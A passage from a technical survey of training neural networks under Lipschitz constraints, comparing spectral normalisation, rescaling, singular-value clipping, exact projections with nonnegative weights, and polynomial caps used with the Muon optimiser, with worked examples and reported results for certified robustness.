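This side effect can matter more than the constraint. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play 54 Atari games. Normalising one layer raised an agent's mean score from 779% to 1,073% of a human player's. They recovered most of that gain by changing only the updates to imitate the effect of normalisation, without constraining the network's function. Better performance after adding spectral normalisation is therefore weak evidence that a smaller Lipschitz constant helped. Gogianu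 and colleagues also found that normalising more than half the layers of a five-layer network worsened its performance, whereas a certificate based on layer norms needs a limit on every layer.

### The time it takes

A round of power iteration multiplies one vector by θᵀ and another by θ. For a dense layer and a batch of 128 images, this adds less than 1% to the arithmetic, because the forward pass needs 128 such products and the backward pass needs about twice as many. For a convolution, the two products become a convolution and its transpose, applied to a single image-sized array. Gouk, Frank, Pfahringer and Cree estimate in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that one round for every layer takes about as long as a forward and backward pass for one image, or a few per cent of a typical training step.

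Measured training times vary more. On CIFAR-10, the GANs of Miyato and colleagues took 10–20% longer to train with spectral normalisation than with the method that scales each row. On the larger images of STL-10, spectral normalisation barely changed the training time. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) used ten rounds per step on a classifier with four convolutional and three dense layers. Each training step took 0.113 seconds, against 0.041 for an ordinary network. Ten rounds take little arithmetic compared with processing a batch of 128 images, so much of the delay probably came from running many small operations one after another, which uses a graphics processor poorly, and from a slower constraint that the paper used for dense layers.

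### Rescaling after the update

Gouk and colleagues apply the division outside the gradient computation. After each ordinary update, they replace every weight matrix by

W ← W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ),

where λ is the limit on the layer's norm. The rule also leaves a matrix alone if its norm is within the limit: with λ = 1, diag(0.6, 0.3) stays as it is, while spectral normalisation scales it up to diag(1, 0.5).

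A trainer can also rescale during the forward pass only those matrices whose norm exceeds the limit. Li and colleagues, for example, do this in every forward pass with a limit of 1, and differentiate through the division. They report that this worked better than rescaling after the update.

Gouk and colleagues wanted networks that make fewer errors on new data, and their tests did not include adversarial attacks. They compared their rule, in three versions for different measures of distance, with common methods against overfitting. These included dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and batch normalisation, which standardises the outputs of each layer. They also tried an earlier method that adds the layers' spectral norms to the loss as a penalty. The accuracies below are for VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100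 classes:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 88.39% | 56.14% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 87.30% | 56.21% |
| Dropout | 89.55% | 53.50% |
| Rescaling (Euclidean) | 88.98% | 57.51% |
| Batch normalisation | 90.45% | 64.17% |
| Batch normalisation and rescaling | 93.25% | 70.19% |

Rescaling alone added about a point, but combining it with batch normalisation added 3 to 6 points over batch normalisation alone. On a stronger network with batch normalisation and shortcut connections, rescaling gained only 0.3 and 0.7 points. On photographs of house numbers, Euclidean rescaling alone lowered VGG accuracy slightly, from 96.95% to 96.59%. The image results include no spread over repeated runs, so differences this small mean little. Batch normalisation combined with a limit on the largest absolute row sum had the highest mean accuracy on seven of ten tabular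 datasets. The 2018 preprint concluded that rescaling alone performs about as well as other methods. In the version published in *Machine Learning* in 2021, Gouk and colleagues made the stronger claim that their networks outperform those trained with other common methods, especially when training data are scarce.

These networks were far from certifiable. The limit chosen for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 was 4 per layer, which over 19 layers allows a Lipschitz constant of up to 4¹⁹, or about 270 billion. Lowering the limit to 2 already made the network fit the data less well.

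A smaller experiment shows how hard it can be to train with a limit of 1. Gouk and colleagues fitted networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons to 1,000 points from the curve sin(x) + 0.2 cos(19x), a slow wave with a fast ripple on top. At moderate limits, the networks fitted the slow wave but not the ripple. With a limit of 1, they failed to fit even the slow wave, although sin(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Gouk and colleagues suspected that the training dynamics were the cause. The ReLUs probably contributed as well. The two-neuron network for |x| in the previous section also has a constant of 1, but the product of its layer norms is 2.

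### Is rescaling a projection?

Rescaling and singular-value clipping give different results for W = diag(3, 1, 0.5) with a limit of 1. Only the first singular value exceeds the limit. Clipping lowers it to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, while rescaling divides all three by 3.

| Method | Result | Frobenius distance from W | Spectral-norm distance from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | diag(1, 1, 0.5) | 2 | 2 |
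| Rescaling | diag(1, 0.333, 0.167) | 2.13 | 2 |

The spectral-norm distance between two matrices is the spectral norm of their difference, so it measures only the largest change in any direction. Both results are equally near by this measure, and no allowed matrix is nearer, because reducing a norm of 3 to 1 requires a change of at least 2. The same argument applies to any matrix and limit. Rescaling after the update is therefore a projection under the spectral-norm distance, which Gouk and colleagues use in their definition. Under the Frobenius norm, the nearest allowed matrix is the clipped one, and rescaling is only an approximate projection.

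A nearest point in the spectral norm may preserve little of the original matrix. In the example, every matrix diag(1, b, c) with b and c between −1 and 1 is at distance 2. That includes diag(1, 0, 0), which maps two directions to zero, and diag(1, −1, −1), which reverses them. The Frobenius norm accounts for changes in all directions, so its nearest point keeps as much of the matrix as possible.

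The difference between clipping and rescaling grows with the size of the layer. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 3 and 99 singular values of 1, and the limit is 1. Clipping changes only the largest singular value and moves the matrix a Frobenius distance of 2. Rescaling also cuts the other 99 to a third and moves the matrix 6.9. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) argues that dividing by the largest singular value may produce a layer that behaves very differently from the one the gradient step produced, which can make training less effective. Rescaling has the advantage of needing only the largest singular value. Clipping needs every singular value above the limit, and the direct way to find them is a full decomposition.

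### Where gradient steps and rescaling conflict

Li and colleagues constructed a small problem in which ordinary gradient steps followed by rescaling lead to the wrong solution. The task is to find the matrix A = diag(a, b), with spectral norm at most 1, that maximises 2a + b. The correct solution is the identity, which gives a value of 3.

The gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b. Suppose training starts at the identity, already the best point, with a step size of 0.1. The update gives diag(1.2, 1.1), and dividing by 1.2 gives diag(1, 0.917). The next step gives diag(1.2, 1.017), which becomes diag(1, 0.847). In general, each step replaces b by

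(b + 0.1) / 1.2,

which converges to 0.5. Training moves away from the optimum and settles at diag(1, 0.5), with a value of 2.5. A smaller step size only slows this down, because the end point is the same for every step size. With clipping, diag(1.2, 1.1) returns to the identity at once, and training that starts at diag(1, 0.5) reaches the identity in five steps.

The end point diag(1, 0.5) has the same proportions as the gradient. If b had a gradient of 0.2 instead of 1, it would settle at 0.1, even though raising it to 1 would improve the result without breaking the limit. So the rule keeps directions with smaller gradients too small, even when increasing them wouldn't require reducing the others.

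The gradient step and the rescaling use different norms. The gradient is the steepest direction when step length is measured in the Frobenius norm, while rescaling finds a nearest point in the spectral norm. Clipping removes this mismatch by changing the projection. Li and colleagues prove that one can instead change the step, by setting all the nonzero singular values of the gradient to the same size. In the example, each step then adds 0.1 to both a and b, and rescaling changes b to (b + 0.1)/1.1, so b converges to 1 over repeated steps.

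Differentiating through the division also changes the outcome. The trainer now stores θ = diag(a, b) and uses A = θ/‖θ‖. As long as a is the larger entry, the value is

(2a + b)/a = 2 + b/a.

Raising a now lowers the value, because it shrinks the ratio b/a. At θ = diag(1, 0.5), where the earlier procedure stopped, the gradient is −0.5 for a and 1 for b. A step of 0.1 gives θ = diag(0.95, 0.6), so A = diag(1, 0.632). The ratio keeps rising until the two entries are equal and A is the identity. If b then overtakes a, the gradient's signs flip, so training with a fixed step size jumps back and forth around the optimum. The steps have to shrink for training to settle.

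Experiments with Muon, a recent optimiser that makes the singular values of each update roughly equal, fit the analysis of Li and colleagues. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained 1,600 small dense networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, with various constraints on the weights. Spectral normalisation reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound with Muon than with the standard optimiser AdamW. One likely reason is that Muon's updates resemble the corrected step, though their fixed size also helps to control the norms.

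In the same experiments with Muon, an approximate form of clipping performed about as well as spectral normalisation or slightly better, so how much rescaling hurts seems to depend heavily on the optimiser. But Newhouse and colleagues ranked the methods by loss and Lipschitz bound, and a method that shrinks useful directions might do worse on certified accuracy.

### How the lost gain compounds

A direction that loses two thirds of its strength in one layer may lose it again in the next. Take ten layers with weights diag(1, 0.333, 0.167), aligned so that each passes its second direction on to the second direction of the next. A signal in that direction keeps

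0.333¹⁰ ≈ 0.00002

of its size. If the trainer had clipped each layer to diag(1, 1, 0.5) instead, the signal would have kept all of it.

The certificate remains valid, because the network's Lipschitz constant is still at most 1, but the weakened direction contributes almost nothing to it. Two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels can be at most about 55 apart, which is the distance from all black to all white. Even a change of that size, entirely in the weakened direction, would move the output by less than 0.001, while a certificate at the test radius of 36/255 needs a gap of 0.2 between the scores. Scaling up the last layer can't restore the signal, because the first direction still passes at full size and would then exceed the Lipschitz limit of 1.

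Training suffers too, because the gradient shrinks by the same factors as it passes back through the same matrices. The early layers therefore receive very little information about the weakened direction.

The signal shrinks even when layers are not perfectly aligned, as real layers rarely are. A large square matrix with independent random entries stretches a typical vector only about half as much as the vector it stretches most. After normalisation, a newly initialised layer of this kind therefore halves a typical signal, and ten such layers reduce it to about 0.001 of its original size, before counting what the ReLUs remove.

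Li and colleagues compared the singular values of a convolutional layer before and after training. With their form of spectral normalisation, many singular values fell to nearly 0 during training. With an approximate form of clipping, most started near 0.5 and some rose towards 1. They attribute the decline to the improper projection, but their counter-example can't fully explain it, because in this experiment they differentiated through the division. Another possible cause is that a direction with little influence on the loss receives almost no gradient. Its singular value in θ then stays about the same while the largest one grows, so its normalised singular value shrinks.

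Whether this is a fault depends on the task. In their GAN experiments, Miyato and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with a penalty that pushes all singular values towards 1. Image quality was similar on CIFAR-10, and the penalty did better on STL-10 for the same number of updates. But widening the discriminator's last layer made images worse with the penalty and not with spectral normalisation. They argued that a discriminator should be able to discard features that aren't useful.

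The lost strength matters more for a classifier with a certificate, and for any task that rewards a network for using its full Lipschitz allowance. Li and colleagues tested one such task, in which a network with Lipschitz constant at most 1 has to make its average outputs for real and generated images as different as possible. With ReLUs, spectral normalisation reached a difference of 7.06, and layers whose singular values all equal 1 reached 8.28. With an activation that sorts pairs of values instead of setting negative ones to zero, the figures were 7.39 and 9.91. One way to avoid losing strength is Björck iteration, which drives all of a layer's singular values towards 1.

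## Computing the exact projection and its cheaper substitutes

Singular-value clipping is the exact projection when the limit applies to the norm of a single matrix. The trainer computes the matrix's singular value decomposition, V = UΣQᵀ, where U and Q hold the singular directions and Σ holds the singular values. It then replaces each singular value σ with min(σ, ρ), where ρ is the limit, and multiplies the three factors back together.

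The proof takes two lines. By von Neumann's trace inequality, the squared Frobenius distance between V and any matrix X is at least

Σᵢ (σᵢ(V) − σᵢ(X))²,

with both lists of singular values in decreasing order. If X has norm at most ρ, this sum is smallest when σᵢ(X) = min(σᵢ(V), ρ), and the clipped matrix reaches that minimum because it keeps V's singular directions. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, prove a more general version, in which the singular values also have a lower limit.

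### When the weights must also be nonnegative

The norm of the product of the weight matrices is a valid bound only under a sign condition, which nonnegative weights satisfy. Training with nonnegative weights requires finding the nearest matrix that meets the norm limit and has no negative entries. Each constraint is easy to enforce on its own, since clipping enforces the norm limit and setting negative entries to zero removes them. But applying each correction once is not enough, because either can undo the other.

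Take V = [[2, 1], [1, 0]] and a limit of 1. Its singular values are 2.414 and 0.414, and clipping gives

[[0.793, 0.5], [0.5, −0.207]].

All entries of V were nonnegative, but clipping made one negative. Setting that entry to zero raises the norm to 1.035. If ten layers each had this norm, the product bound would be about 1.4 instead of 1.

The exact projection is easy to find for a matrix this small. It must be symmetric, because V is, and its last entry must be 0, because the norm limit alone would make that entry negative, which the sign condition forbids. The projection therefore has the form [[a, b], [b, 0]], whose norm is 1 when b² = 1 − a. Minimising the distance to V under this condition gives b³ + 2b − 1 = 0, so b = 0.453 and a = 0.794.

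| Method | Result | Norm | Distance from V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip only | [[0.793, 0.5], [0.5, −0.207]] | 1 | 1.414 |
| Clip, then zero | [[0.793, 0.5], [0.5, 0]] | 1.035 | 1.399 |
| Repeat both until they settle | [[0.764, 0.486], [0.486, 0]] | 1 | 1.434 |
| Rescale | [[0.828, 0.414], [0.414, 0]] | 1 | 1.435 |
| Exact projection | [[0.794, 0.453], [0.453, 0]] | 1 | 1.432 |

The first two results are nearer to V than the exact projection, but neither is allowed. Repeating the two corrections leads to an allowed matrix, though not the nearest one. Rescaling a nonnegative matrix produces an allowed matrix in a single pass, because dividing by a positive number cannot create negative entries. If V has negative entries, the trainer sets them to zero before rescaling.

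In this example, rescaling moves V only 0.2% further than the exact projection does. The gap can be much larger, as with the earlier matrix with one singular value of 3 and 99 of 1, and small gaps can add up over many updates. The sign condition does not remove this problem, since repeated rescaling led training to diag(1, 0.5) instead of the identity in an example with only nonnegative matrices.

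A similar choice arises when a network learns its activation functions as well as its weights. In *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions*, Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues (2022) used piecewise-linear activations whose slopes must stay between −1 and 1. An earlier method divided the function by its steepest slope after each training step, so one steep piece flattened all the others. Ducotterd and colleagues replaced the division with a projection and report much better performance at the same speed.

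### The dual forward–backward algorithm

Repeating the two corrections misses the nearest point because each pass starts only from the latest matrix and ignores how far the earlier passes moved it from V. The dual forward–backward algorithm keeps a record of the correction for the norm in a second matrix, Y. Neacșu uses it to find the nearest nonnegative X that satisfies ‖AXB‖ ≤ ρ, where A is the product of the later weight matrices and B the product of the earlier ones. In pseudocode:

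```
project(V, A, B, ρ):
    Y ← 0
    choose γ between 0 and 2 / (‖A‖·‖B‖)²
    repeat:
        X ← max(V − AᵀYBᵀ, 0)
        Z ← Y + γ·AXB
        Y ← Z − γ·clip(Z/γ, ρ)
    until X settles and ‖AXB‖ ≤ ρ·(1 + tolerance)
    return X
```

The first line of the loop subtracts the recorded correction from V, then projects the result onto the nonnegative matrices by setting negative entries to zero. Every candidate X therefore satisfies the sign condition.

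The second line adds the current product AXB, multiplied by the step size γ, to the record.

The third line uses singular-value clipping, the projection onto the norm limit, to replace each singular value s of Z with s − min(s, γρ). This reduces singular values above γρ by γρ and sets the rest to zero. Directions in which AXB stays within the limit therefore drop out of Y, while directions in which it exceeds the limit build up, and the next round subtracts more from V in those directions.

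When Y stops changing, the last two lines imply that AXB equals a clipped matrix, so the norm of AXB is at most ρ. Neacșu notes that X converges to the exact projection from any starting Y. The step size may vary between rounds, as long as it stays between ε and 2/(‖A‖·‖B‖)² − ε for some fixed ε > 0.

For the example above, A and B are identity matrices. With γ = 1, the algorithm gives:

| Round | X | Norm | Distance from V |
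|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [[2, 1], [1, 0]] | 2.414 | 0 |
| 2 | [[0.793, 0.5], [0.5, 0]] | 1.035 | 1.399 |
| 3 | [[0.794, 0.461], [0.461, 0]] | 1.006 | 1.426 |
| 4 | [[0.794, 0.455], [0.455, 0]] | 1.001 | 1.431 |
| 5 | [[0.794, 0.454], [0.454, 0]] | 1.0002 | 1.432 |

The second round gives the same result as clipping once and setting the negative entry to zero. Each later round removes about four fifths of the remaining excess.

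Convergence can be much slower when A or B shrinks some directions far more than others. Let A be the identity, B = diag(1, 0.1), V = diag(1, 12) and ρ = 1. The exact projection is diag(1, 10). With γ = 1, the second entry after n corrections is 10 + 2 · 0.99ⁿ, so each correction removes 1% of the remaining error. After 100 corrections, the norm of AXB is still 1.07, and the entry takes 528 corrections to come within 0.01 of its final value.

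Neacșu also gives an accelerated version, though she did not implement it. It fixes γ at 1/(‖A‖·‖B‖)² and starts each round n from a point slightly beyond the latest Y:

Yₙ + (n − 1)/(n + α) · (Yₙ − Yₙ₋₁), with α > 2.

This point replaces Y in the first two lines of the loop, and the rest stays the same. In the worst case, the basic version's error shrinks like 1/√n, which acceleration improves to 1/n.

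### Projected SGD and projected Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small batch of training examples. Projected SGD runs the projection after every update:

```
for each batch:
    for each layer k = 1, …, K:
        A ← W_K ⋯ W_(k+1)      (identity for the last layer)
        B ← W_(k−1) ⋯ W_1      (identity for the first layer)
        G ← gradient of the loss with respect to W_k
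        V ← W_k − α·G
        W_k ← project(V, A, B, ρ)
        b_k ← b_k − α·(gradient with respect to b_k)
```

A and B must contain the current weights, including those of layers already updated on the same batch. The gradients don't have to be current, so the trainer can save time by computing them all once per batch. The gradients for layers updated later are then slightly out of date, but the projection still enforces the limit. If the limit applies to each layer's norm separately, A and B are identity matrices and the trainer can update all layers at once.

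Adam, a widely used optimiser, adapts the step size to each weight. Projected Adam changes only the line that computes V:

```
M ← β₁·M + (1 − β₁)·G
S ← β₂·S + (1 − β₂)·G²               (entry by entry)
V ← W_k − α·M̂ / (√Ŝ + ε)             (entry by entry)
```

M is a running average of the gradients, and S is a running average of their squares. M̂ and Ŝ are the same averages, corrected for starting at zero.

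With exact projection, Adam can settle on worse weights than SGD, although Neacșu treats all optimisers as variants of the gradient step. Suppose a layer has one neuron with weights (a, b) and a norm limit of 1, and the task is to maximise 2a + b. Projected SGD reaches the best weights, (0.894, 0.447), which give a value of 2.236. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so with steady gradients it moves both weights by the same amount. Projected Adam therefore settles at (0.707, 0.707), with a value of 2.121, even though every projection is exact.

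Adam in effect measures distance with a different weight for each entry, while the projection weights all entries equally. This mismatch resembles the one between gradient steps and rescaling. Weighting each squared difference in the projection by √Ŝ would remove the error, but clipping would no longer compute the projection.

Neacșu used variants of this constrained training throughout her doctoral work. *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms* (Neacșu, 2023) describes its extension to networks that remove noise from audio signals. The section on small networks below reports how much using the exact projection changed accuracy in her gesture experiments.

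### How many decompositions this takes

Every round of the inner loop requires a singular value decomposition, so training a network with K layers, R rounds per projection and T updates takes K · R · T decompositions. Limiting each layer's norm without the sign condition takes only K · T.

Kastner and colleagues measured how long one decomposition takes on an Nvidia L40S graphics processor, and compared it with clipping by matrix polynomials, the substitute described below:

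| Matrix size | Decomposition | Matrix polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 2.5 ms | 2.2 ms |
| 512 × 512 | 17.4 ms | 2.3 ms |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 51.2 ms | 4.9 ms |

At these speeds, clipping four layers of 1,024 by 1,024 weights takes 0.2 seconds per update, or 34 minutes over 10,000 updates. With nonnegative weights and 20 rounds per projection, it takes about 4 seconds per update, or 11 hours in total. Four layers of 128 by 128 weights would take 0.2 seconds per update even with 20 rounds, so the exact method is practical for small networks.

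Limiting the norm of the whole product can take less computation than one would expect from these figures. The matrix AXB has one row for each output of the network and one column for each input, whichever layer the trainer is updating. If the network distinguishes seven gestures, the matrix has seven rows and is quick to decompose even if the hidden layers are wide. Multiplying by A and B then takes a larger share of the time.

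### Stopping early and projecting less often

Running fewer rounds saves time but usually leaves the norm above the limit. In the worked example, every candidate is nonnegative, but the candidates' norms approach 1 from above. If each layer has its own limit, the layers' norms multiply, so ten layers that each stop at 1.006 give the network a bound of 1.06. If the limit applies to the norm of the whole product, the network's bound is the final value of ‖AXB‖, so only the excess left by the latest projection matters.

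A final rescaling removes the excess. In the example, dividing the third candidate by its norm of 1.006 gives an allowed matrix at distance 1.432 from V, which matches the exact projection's distance to three decimals. When convergence is fast, stopping early can therefore keep most of the benefit of the exact method. The trainer can also start each projection from the Y of the previous update, since V changes little between updates.

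Projecting only after every tenth or hundredth update also saves time. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* clips every 100 steps and reports no noticeable extra computation. Kastner and colleagues clipped even less often, in some experiments once every 200,000 steps. They wanted to keep networks able to learn new tasks, and occasional violations of the constraint do no harm for that purpose.

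Between projections, the weights can drift out of the constraint set. If each update has spectral norm at most η, then k updates can raise a layer's norm from 1 to at most 1 + kη. With η = 0.001 and a projection every 100 updates, the bound is 1.1 for each layer and about 2.6 for the product of the norms over ten layers. Adam gives no similarly useful bound because it changes each entry by roughly its step size α. If all the changes have the same sign, a single update of a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with α = 0.001 has a spectral norm of about 1.

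A certificate depends only on the final weights, so it still holds if the weights violate the Lipschitz constraint during training, provided the trainer projects them at the end. But that last projection may change the weights a lot and lower accuracy, with no further training to recover it. Projecting after every update near the end of training avoids this.

### Clipping with matrix polynomials

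Graphics processors multiply matrices very quickly but compute singular value decompositions comparatively slowly. Newhouse and colleagues therefore approximate clipping with polynomials that contain only odd powers. If W = UΣQᵀ, then

WWᵀW = UΣ³Qᵀ,

because the inner pairs of U and Q cancel. So W − αWWᵀW turns every singular value σ into σ − ασ³ without anyone having to compute σ. Other odd polynomials work the same way.

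Their *spectral soft cap* applies two such polynomials in turn, first x − αx³ and then x + αx³. The cubic terms nearly cancel, and the result is

x − 3α²x⁵ + 3α³x⁷ − α⁴x⁹.

High powers of a small number are tiny, so the operation reduces large singular values and hardly changes small ones. It takes four matrix multiplications.

The strength α depends on the size of the update. With a suitable implementation of the optimiser Muon, the update's spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. If a layer's spectral norm starts at or below a limit of 1, no singular value can exceed 1 + η after the update. Newhouse and colleagues solve a quartic equation to find the smallest α for which the soft cap maps 1 + η back to 1. They prove that this keeps the norm at or below the limit throughout training. The guarantee does not extend to AdamW, a common variant of Adam, because AdamW does not bound the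 spectral norm of its updates.

With η = 0.1, the required α is 0.159. The next table shows how four singular values change under exact clipping, rescaling and a smooth formula that two 2026 papers use.

| Singular value after the update | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact clipping | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Soft cap | 1 | 0.936 | 0.861 | 0.498 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.455 |
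| Smooth formula | 0.740 | 0.707 | 0.669 | 0.447 |

The soft cap lowers some singular values already within the limit, but it barely changes the small ones. For small η, it lowers a singular value x by about ηx⁵ per update, whereas rescaling from 1 + η lowers it by about ηx. At x = 0.5, the soft cap's reduction is one sixteenth as large. The soft cap can still shrink weights more than necessary, because α is chosen on the assumption that every update raises the largest singular value by the full η.

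The *spectral hard cap* aims at exact clipping. It starts from the identity

min(σ, ρ) = ½(ρ + σ − |ρ − σ|),

which replaces the minimum with an absolute value. The absolute value of a number is the number times its sign, and matrices have a similar operation. The matrix sign of W is UQᵀ, which has the same singular directions as W but singular values of 1. The hard cap first computes O = UQᵀ, and then the matrix sign S of ρI − OWᵀ, which records whether each singular value is below or above the limit. The clipped matrix is

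½(ρO + W − S(ρO − W)).

With exact matrix signs, this formula would give exactly the same result as a decomposition. In practice, the trainer approximates them by Newton–Schulz iteration, whose simplest form is the Björck iteration

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX.

If the matrix starts with a norm of at most 1, each round moves all its nonzero singular values closer to 1. Small values grow by only about half per round, so a singular value of 0.001 needs more than 17 rounds. Researchers have found other polynomials that need fewer rounds but lose some precision.

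The precision matters most for singular values above the limit. The hard cap maps such a value to ρ times O's approximation of 1, so if that approximation is 2% too high, the result exceeds the limit by 2%. Newhouse and colleagues warn that these errors can accumulate late in training, when the updates shrink as the learning rate falls to zero but the approximation error does not. The soft cap avoids this because its strength falls with the learning rate.

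In experiments by Kastner and colleagues, clipping by Newton–Schulz iteration gave worse results than clipping by decomposition. They attributed this to the loss of precision, but they measured relative errors of only about 0.01%, so the explanation is not fully convincing. For convolutions, they clip the kernel after reshaping it into a matrix. This would not be enough for a certificate, because the Lipschitz constant of a convolution depends on a much larger matrix.

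None of these polynomials guarantees nonnegative weights, because subtracting a multiple of WWᵀW can make entries negative. They could in principle replace the decomposition in every round of the dual forward–backward algorithm, but each round would then introduce approximation errors, and the convergence result, which assumes exact projections, would no longer apply as it stands.

### Seven constraints compared

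Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting the weights. Besides the two caps and spectral normalisation, they tested:

- weight decay, which multiplies all weights by a number slightly below 1 at every update;
- spectral weight decay, which shrinks only the largest singular value;
- the *spectral hammer*, which sets the largest singular value to the limit at every update;
- a polynomial that drives all singular values towards the same value.

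One comparison used Muon to train three-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on CIFAR-10. Spectral normalisation and the two caps came within 1% of the accuracy of a baseline with ordinary weight decay, and had lower Lipschitz bounds. The remaining methods came within 4%. The best settings for spectral normalisation and the caps allowed each layer a norm of 5 or 6, so the results provide little evidence about training with a limit of 1.

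The spectral hammer did not keep every singular value within its limit, because one update can push several above it and the hammer corrects only the largest. Despite having no guarantee, it gave the best trade-off between loss and Lipschitz bound with AdamW, whose updates tend to concentrate in a few directions. Newhouse and colleagues did not test the two caps with AdamW, because they had designed them for Muon.

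Muon also turns ordinary weight decay into a strict constraint. If the decay strength is λ, each update multiplies the weights by 1 − λη and then adds a matrix of norm at most η. A norm of w therefore becomes at most

(1 − λη)w + η,

which equals w when w = 1/λ. Weights that start with a norm below 1/λ can never exceed it. Under AdamW the same decay gives no comparable bound, which may explain why switching to Muon improved the trade-off for weight decay.

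To test robustness directly, Newhouse and colleagues trained two networks to about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with Muon and the soft cap and the other with AdamW and weight decay. The Muon network had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the AdamW network had a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds use root-mean-square distance, which divides a vector's length by the square root of its number of entries. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, they correspond to about 0.87 and 435 in Euclidean distance. The Muon network kept more of its accuracy under attack on 2,000 test images.

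A bound of 0.87 is small enough for useful certificates, but Newhouse and colleagues reported only accuracy under attack. The two networks differ in both optimiser and constraint, so the experiment does not show how much the soft cap contributed.

### The bounds reached on transformers

Transformers need other changes before weight limits can give a finite Lipschitz bound. Newhouse and colleagues removed the layers that normalise activations, replaced the sum at each shortcut connection with a weighted average, and scaled down the attention scores. The bound for attention depends on the size of its inputs, so they first bounded the activations and then the Lipschitz constant, layer by layer.

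A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's text correctly 60% of the time. Its validation loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The lowest loss in their search was 1.20, from a model with a bound of about 6.

The results were much weaker for a transformer with 145 million parameters trained on web text:

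| Constraint | Limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no constraint | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation, four times the data | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

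At a limit of 8, the soft cap and spectral normalisation were almost equally accurate, while the hard cap, which is the closest of the three to exact clipping, was the least accurate. The table therefore does not support the idea that a more exact projection raises accuracy, at least with Muon and loose limits. Matching the standard model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be useful as a certificate. The small activations suggest that the true sensitivity is far lower, but they were measured on a single batch of text, so it could be higher on other inputs.

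The constraints stabilised training. The same model diverged when it had neither normalisation layers nor a weight limit. Spectral normalisation exceeded its stated limit by about 10% in these runs because the trainer used only two rounds of power iteration per update.

### Updates that never leave the constraint set

The combination of Muon and weight decay belongs to an older family of algorithms that need no projection, called conditional gradient or Frank–Wolfe methods. Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, study one of them, Scion. It finds the allowed matrix that points most directly against the gradient and moves the weights part of the way towards it:

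W ← (1 − γ)W − γρO,

where O is the matrix sign of the gradient (or of its running average) and γ lies between 0 and 1. Both W and −ρO have norm at most ρ, and the constraint set is convex, so the new W satisfies the limit as well.

This update also avoids the error that rescaling causes in the example where training should reach the identity. Maximising 2a + b means minimising the loss −(2a + b), whose gradient is diag(−2, −1). Its matrix sign O is minus the identity, so with ρ = 1 every step moves W straight towards the identity. Each update requires one matrix sign and no clipping. But O can have negative entries, so the simple formula does not extend to nonnegative weights. If Newton–Schulz iteration makes O slightly too large, the weights can also exceed the limit by the same proportion.

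Pot and colleagues also tried a version of Scion that uses the matrix sign to clip the weights after each step. They found that the best learning rate for a narrow network worked for wider ones too, which saves a separate search for each size.

Two other papers from 2026 clip the updates or gradients of large language models instead of their weights. *Musec* (2026) calls a full decomposition at every step prohibitively expensive. It replaces clipping at a limit D with the smooth formula

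Dσ / √(σ² + D²),

which the trainer can compute with five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration in 16-bit arithmetic. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) uses the same kind of formula and reports lower validation loss with several optimisers. It also proves that clipping the updates in this framework amounts to a Frank–Wolfe method with a spectral-norm constraint.

The smooth formula would be a poor choice for clipping the weights themselves at every update, because each application adds 1/D² to 1/σ² and so shrinks the singular values again. With D = 1 and no gradient to counteract the shrinkage, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.707 after one application and to 0.1 after 99. Repeated exact clipping leaves it at 1.

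Even exact clipping does not stop small singular values from shrinking. Kastner and colleagues trained networks on sequences of unrelated tasks and found that an upper limit on the singular values helped considerably. Adding a lower limit helped more, because it kept gradients from fading in directions with small singular values. If both limits are set to 1, every singular value must equal 1, as in an orthogonal layer.

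## Training with orthogonal weights in deel-lip and similar libraries

A certificate requires a limit only on each layer's largest singular value, but orthogonal training also fixes the others at 1 because small singular values weaken the signal. Activations that block part of the signal weaken it too. In either case, the scores vary less than the Lipschitz limit allows, which shrinks the gaps between them and therefore the certified radii.

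### Why ReLU networks waste part of their Lipschitz allowance

A two-class classifier can compute a single score f(x) and predict the class from its sign. If f has Lipschitz constant 1, the score can't reach zero at any point closer to x than |f(x)|, so |f(x)| is a certified radius and can't exceed the distance to the decision boundary. The function that reaches this maximum everywhere is the signed distance function, which equals the distance to the boundary on one side and minus that distance on the other. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues show in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022) that among classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, this one has the largest certificates. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, because a step directly away from the boundary changes the distance by exactly the length of the step.

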